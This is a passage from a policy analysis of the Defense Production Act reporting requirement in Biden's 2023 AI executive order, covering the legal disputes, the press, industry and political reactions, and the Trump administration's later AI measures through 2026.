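Many of the order's opponents thought even requiring the reports was illegal. In February 2024, twenty states sent Raimondo a letter objecting to the order. According to the Utah Attorney General, who led the group, they argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology.

A House subcommittee took up the complaint the next month in a hearing published as *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024). Its Republican chair, Nancy Mace, asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" She said that AI was not going away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". She also doubted that the Commerce Department could keep companies' secrets from China when hackers had broken into Raimondo's email.

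Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, gave the subcommittee a fuller legal argument in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said that the Act exists to increase production in emergencies, but that Section 4.2 would produce only "reams of filings" and might discourage companies from building the largest models. He also saw no emergency, because the United States already led the world in AI. Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, and he argued that Biden should not have made the decision for it. At the hearing, Chilson added that the order offered "no limiting principle", so a president could use the same reasoning to demand secret plans from other new industries.

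Some critics exaggerated the order as much as Biden had. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to government-run testing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favors light regulation, said the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". That is a fair objection to Biden's sentence about proof, but section 4.2(a) did not require developers to prove anything of the kind.

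Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, concedes more than Chilson and makes an argument that is harder to answer. Mehra accepts that section 705 is a plausible basis for the reports and that its language is broad. But the section covers only information the president needs to carry out the Act, so the reports must help keep critical goods and services available for national defense. Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear connection, or "nexus", between an executive order and the purpose of the statute behind it. Mehra argues that Biden's order lacked one because it addressed harms such as fraud, bias and lost jobs. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find that Congress has handed over decisions of great economic or political importance. Mehra thinks a narrower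 order, aimed at specific foreign threats, could be lawful.

The best reply to the objection about emergencies is the text of the Act. Section 705 does not require an emergency, as Bullock and colleagues point out, and it lets the president decide whether information is needed. Congress has also repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defense, which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Biden had made the objection look stronger than it was by comparing his order to a war and a pandemic. Bullock and colleagues are equally unconvinced that a law about production cannot cover safety, since testing is part of making any complex product. When the Commerce Department used section 705 in 2018 to study the supply chain of the C-17, a military transport plane, its report included more than ten pages on physical security and cybersecurity.

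The argument that there is no link to defense also has a gap. The social harms that Mehra quotes come from the order's opening sections, which apply to the whole order. Section 4.2(a) has its own stated purpose, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The tests it lists concern threats such as biological weapons and hacking, which are much easier to connect with defense than bias or lost jobs are.

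The open-ended reporting requirement is more troubling. Bullock and colleagues, who otherwise find the public arguments against the order weak, acknowledge that earlier surveys covered an industry at one point in time, whereas Biden wanted information "on an ongoing basis". They also note that George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to using section 705 for peacetime industry surveys because it would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business.

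The order's defenders at the hearing relied less on the Act than on Congress's failure to legislate, which does not itself give a president legal authority. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that none of the 28 AI bills Chilson had mentioned had become law, and that this inaction left a vacuum for the president to fill. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said that the dispute over the DPA would disappear if Congress legislated.

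Nobody had challenged the requirement in court by July 2024. Blanchard had predicted this, because nearly all the companies it could affect were already working with the government voluntarily.

### What the government collected

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. By October the companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department did not name the companies or describe any results. Section 705 generally keeps such information confidential if a company asks, so outsiders could not judge how rigorous the tests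 were or whether any had revealed a serious danger.

In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would require companies to report any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

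The proposal kept the general compute threshold at 10^26 operations and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and no longer required all the machines to be in one data center. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

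The proposal also gave a more military reason for the reports than Biden had. It said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were adopting AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply models reliable and secure enough for defense. The government also needed to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. This rationale supplies much of the nexus that Mehra found missing. But it treats the reports as a study of an industry, and such a study does not require companies to prove that a product is safe before selling it. The proposed rule, like the order, set no safety standard that models had to meet and gave the department no power to stop a release.

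Another part of the department, its new AI Safety Institute, did the work that most resembled Biden's promise. The institute signed agreements with two leading developers, and by October 2024 it had finished testing one advanced model before release. These tests were independent of the developer, but the companies had agreed to them voluntarily.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed rule, and the department had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change section 705. The quarterly reporting never began.

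## How press, industry and politicians responded, from the signing to 2026

### The first reports

Many reporters wrote their stories before Biden spoke. The White House had released a summary of the order and briefed journalists by phone the day before, so the early coverage drew more on those sources than on the speech. Boak and O'Brien's Associated Press story, which appeared at 6:11 that morning, led with new standards for industry, protections for consumers and a long list of tasks for agencies. Reuters, in a story that Carrier Management republished, gave more prominence to the requirement that developers of risky systems share their safety test results, as did Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*.

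NPR's fuller report, *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI*, carried by Michigan Public, quoted the speech, including Biden's line that AI "must be governed". But its headline came from an interview with Jeff Zients, who said the order put "pressure tests" into the development of AI and companies "can't grade their own homework". Both this and Biden's promise of independent tests suggested outside examiners, but the order did not require them. NPR added that the government still lacked enforcement power overall and White House officials were leaving this to Congress.

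Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order*, published on the day Harris spoke in London, was the most skeptical of the early news reports. It described Biden's approach as "more carrot than stick" and listed what he had left out. The order did not require companies to get a license for the most advanced models, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed licensing. It also did not require them to disclose their training data or the size of their models, and it banned none of the riskiest uses of AI. Axios said it was unclear what the government could do about a bad test result.

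According to the trade publication CIO Dive, a senior official had earlier said that the White House had not considered restrictions on systems already available to the public, such as taking them off the market.

### Was it the most significant action by any government?

The administration made this boast in at least three forms. Its written summary, which appears in The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023), applied the boast to a group of measures on testing and infrastructure and to "the field of AI safety". Bruce Reed called the order the "strongest set of actions" any government had taken. Biden's version was the broadest because it covered safety, security and trust and added "anywhere in the world".

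Few reporters tested the claim. Reuters and Zahn quoted Reed's version and attributed it to him. InformationWeek's *Biden Pens Landmark AI Executive Order* more cautiously called the order the most significant American regulatory action on AI's harms so far. A senior official told reporters, when comparing the United States with other countries, "I would push back on any notion that we are behind anyone."

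Biden could reasonably claim to be ahead of Europe. After more than two years, the European Union was still negotiating a comprehensive law on the riskiest uses of AI, and Axios noted that its fines would not take effect before 2025. However, the European law would carry penalties for a wide range of companies, and a new leader could not revoke it alone.

China is a more difficult comparison for Biden. Boak and O'Brien wrote only that it "has also set some rules", but those national regulations had been binding on companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public since 15 August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Much of this was censorship, since the regulations also required output to reflect "core socialist values", and they dealt less with dangers such as AI-designed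 pathogens than Biden's order did. But China's rules applied to companies whose products were already in use, while Biden's reporting requirement covered no model then on sale.

The boast was wrong as a claim about what governments had made companies do, and is most defensible as a claim about the order's breadth. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who favors regulation, told Scientific American that the order was "really, really big", partly because it involved so many government bodies.

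### Industry

The large AI companies mostly welcomed the order. In Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "another critical step forward". Kent Walker of Google was confident that the company's existing practices would "align with [the order's] principles". An OpenAI spokesperson thanked Biden and Harris for their leadership, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, approved of the emphasis on testing because "you can't manage what you can't measure", according to VentureBeat's *Biden AI exec order rolls out to applause, concerns of overreach*.

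Supporting the order required little of the companies. Most had made similar promises in July, and none had to change a product it was already selling. Several also hoped to do business with the government. Smith said AI could lower the government's costs, Walker mentioned better public services, and Amazon promised to help its public-sector customers carry out the order. IBM's statement was entirely about the government's use of AI, and said the order sent a message that AI "used by the United States government will be responsible AI".

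The Fortune article *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) reported OpenAI's thanks and other mild reactions, despite its headline. Michael Santoro, a business professor at Santa Clara University, told Jones that companies might prefer the American approach to the European one because the American approach acknowledged AI's benefits as well as its risks. Neil Serebryany, who ran an AI security company, pointed out that the order, unlike the July promises, contained a legal requirement, and that the government could sue a company that ignored it.

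The sharpest attack from industry came from NetChoice, a trade association, which called the order an "AI Red Tape Wishlist" that would keep new competitors out of the market and greatly expand federal power. According to The Washington Times (2023), NetChoice preferred better enforcement of existing laws, and its members included Amazon, Google and Meta, even though Amazon and Google praised the order. NetChoice's concern for newcomers is hard to apply to the reporting requirement, because very few startups could afford to train a model above the compute threshold. It makes more sense as a prediction that agencies would use the order's many other tasks to write rules for everyone.

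The US Chamber of Commerce had a mixed response. Tom Quaadman, who led its technology center, called the order a step toward a sound national framework and liked its plans to attract skilled workers. But he thought the short deadlines would leave too little time for consultation and lead to badly informed rules. He also warned the Federal Trade Commission not to treat the order as "a license to do as they please". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute was harsher, saying the order's "everything-and-the-kitchen-sink approach" could damage American competitiveness.

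### Civil society and academics

Critics outside industry mainly complained that the order did too little to compel compliance. Sarah Kreps, who directed Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Zahn that it struck "the right tone" but lacked "an enforcement and implementation mechanism". Alla Valente, an analyst at the research company Forrester, wanted mandatory requirements rather than more voluntary frameworks. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, found "a lot to like" but thought the order's effect would depend on how much of it was binding.

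Their criticism applies to most of what the order asked of the private sector, including labeling, hiring and tenant screening. It applies less to the reporting requirement, which the DPA backed with penalties. Kreps also predicted that Biden's appeal for a privacy law was unlikely to succeed. She told Popular Science that both parties wanted action but could not agree on what it should look like.

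Albert Fox Cahn, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, said many AI tools on the market were already illegal and that the worst kinds, such as facial recognition, deserved bans. He said the White House was relying on audits that companies and agencies could easily game, and he called many of its proposals "regulatory theater, allowing abusive AI to stay on the market".

Groups that had worked with the administration were more positive. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, which had met with the White House while it was drafting the order, said the aim was to hold "the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable". Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had not expected such a broad order. She particularly welcomed rules on what AI the government could buy, which her group had requested for years. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a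 consumer group, called the order a vital beginning but "only a first step". Ifeoma Ajunwa noted that the order did not require enforcement against discriminatory hiring software, although employers already used such tools routinely.

### Republican opposition and repeal

Organized political opposition became visible in January 2024, just before the first major deadlines. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, which reproduces the opening of a Politico article, reported that technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were focusing on Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to obtain information from companies. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said, "There's not a national emergency" on AI. His opposition mattered because he had been working with Chuck Schumer on the legislation Biden had requested in his speech. The attorneys general's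 letter and the House hearing followed within two months.

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked many of Biden's other actions.

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump gave his reasons in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He argued that existing policies were holding back American innovation and that AI had to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite its instructions on how agencies used and bought AI, and the White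 House had 180 days to produce an action plan for keeping the United States ahead.

The first reason is a weak argument against the reporting requirement, because the Commerce Department estimated that the paperwork would cost a trivial amount compared with training the models. Opponents had a better case if they feared what the reports might lead to. The second reason seems aimed at the order's work on discrimination, which had nothing to do with the DPA.

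### The Defense Production Act against AI companies

Trump's officials later considered using the Defense Production Act (DPA) much more aggressively than Biden had. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to let the military use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, without the company's restrictions. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms, but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened either to use the DPA to make the company adapt the model or to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would force Pentagon contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

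Biden had only gathered information under the Act. Hegseth was probably threatening to use the much stronger powers of Title I, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal answer depended on what the government demanded:

- If it wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the product. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad language on allocation arguably favored the government.
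- If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that would look much more like a new product. The Act does not clearly authorize such a demand, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

Biden's order had made one of Anthropic's possible defenses harder to argue, because the government had already applied the Act to AI. Rozenshtein also found it ironic that Republicans had called Biden's far milder reporting requirement overreach. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one was based on Anthropic being a danger to the military's supplies and the other on its technology being essential to national defense.

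Democrats now objected to the use of the Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed it to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The administration carried out its other threat instead. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

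The Act came up again in November 2026, this time over Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using it to press Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The law gives a president no say over a company's personnel, but an unnamed official told The Washington Post that the government could have used it to move Nvidia's production toward less profitable military work (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*). Huang returned 11 days after resigning.

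### Voluntary access and the withdrawal of two models

By spring 2026, the Trump administration also wanted early information about powerful models. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and officials became more worried when OpenAI released a model with similar abilities. In May, Loesel (2026), of the free-market James Madison Institute, complained that the government was reportedly building something "remarkably similar, and arguably more intrusive" than the requirement Trump had repealed.

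Trump postponed a planned order that month, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A draft had given the government 90 days with each new model. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. The order still credited the country's progress in AI to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration, as quoted by the legal website Just Security.

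The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how the new system was meant to work. Agencies would develop classified tests of how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers of these models could then choose to let the government examine them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, received access. The order said it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

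Biden's order required developers to give officials documents about models above a compute threshold. Trump's order made participation voluntary, but it offered officials access to the models themselves and used capability tests to select them. This made it closer to the independent testing Biden had described, though it was also much narrower. The Congressional Research Service saw a continuing shift from AI safety toward security, and warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

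On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Biden's aides had not considered such a step for models already in public use. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut the models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The department relied on export control law, which the government had never before enforced to control access to an AI model, as Lawfare pointed out. Lawyers disputed whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

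About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Both models returned on 1 July.

| Measure | What it asked of companies | Compulsory? | Could it keep a model from the public? |
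|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's description in the speech | Prove that the most powerful systems are safe before use | Yes | Yes, by implication |
| Section 4.2(a) of Biden's order | Report on training, security and test results | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Give officials up to 30 days with a new model | No | No |
| Commerce directive of 12 June 2026 | Cut off foreign nationals from two models | Yes | Yes, in practice |

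The directive angered some of the same people who had opposed Biden's order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* described it as the compulsory preclearance that Trump had just disavowed, imposed with even less process than the voluntary system. The directive also affected other companies. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

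In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that these steps together amounted to licensing. His paper, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, contrasts them with Biden's order, whose two main sets of rules for AI and cloud companies were small by comparison. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he sees little reason to trust the administration, given its secrecy and its feud with Anthropic. "Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. It is harder to judge whether the term fits the whole system, because the administration did not publish the voluntary framework it finalized in August.

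*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not cover cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. But the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the rules, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that this favored the big companies that had read them. A coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models it covered.
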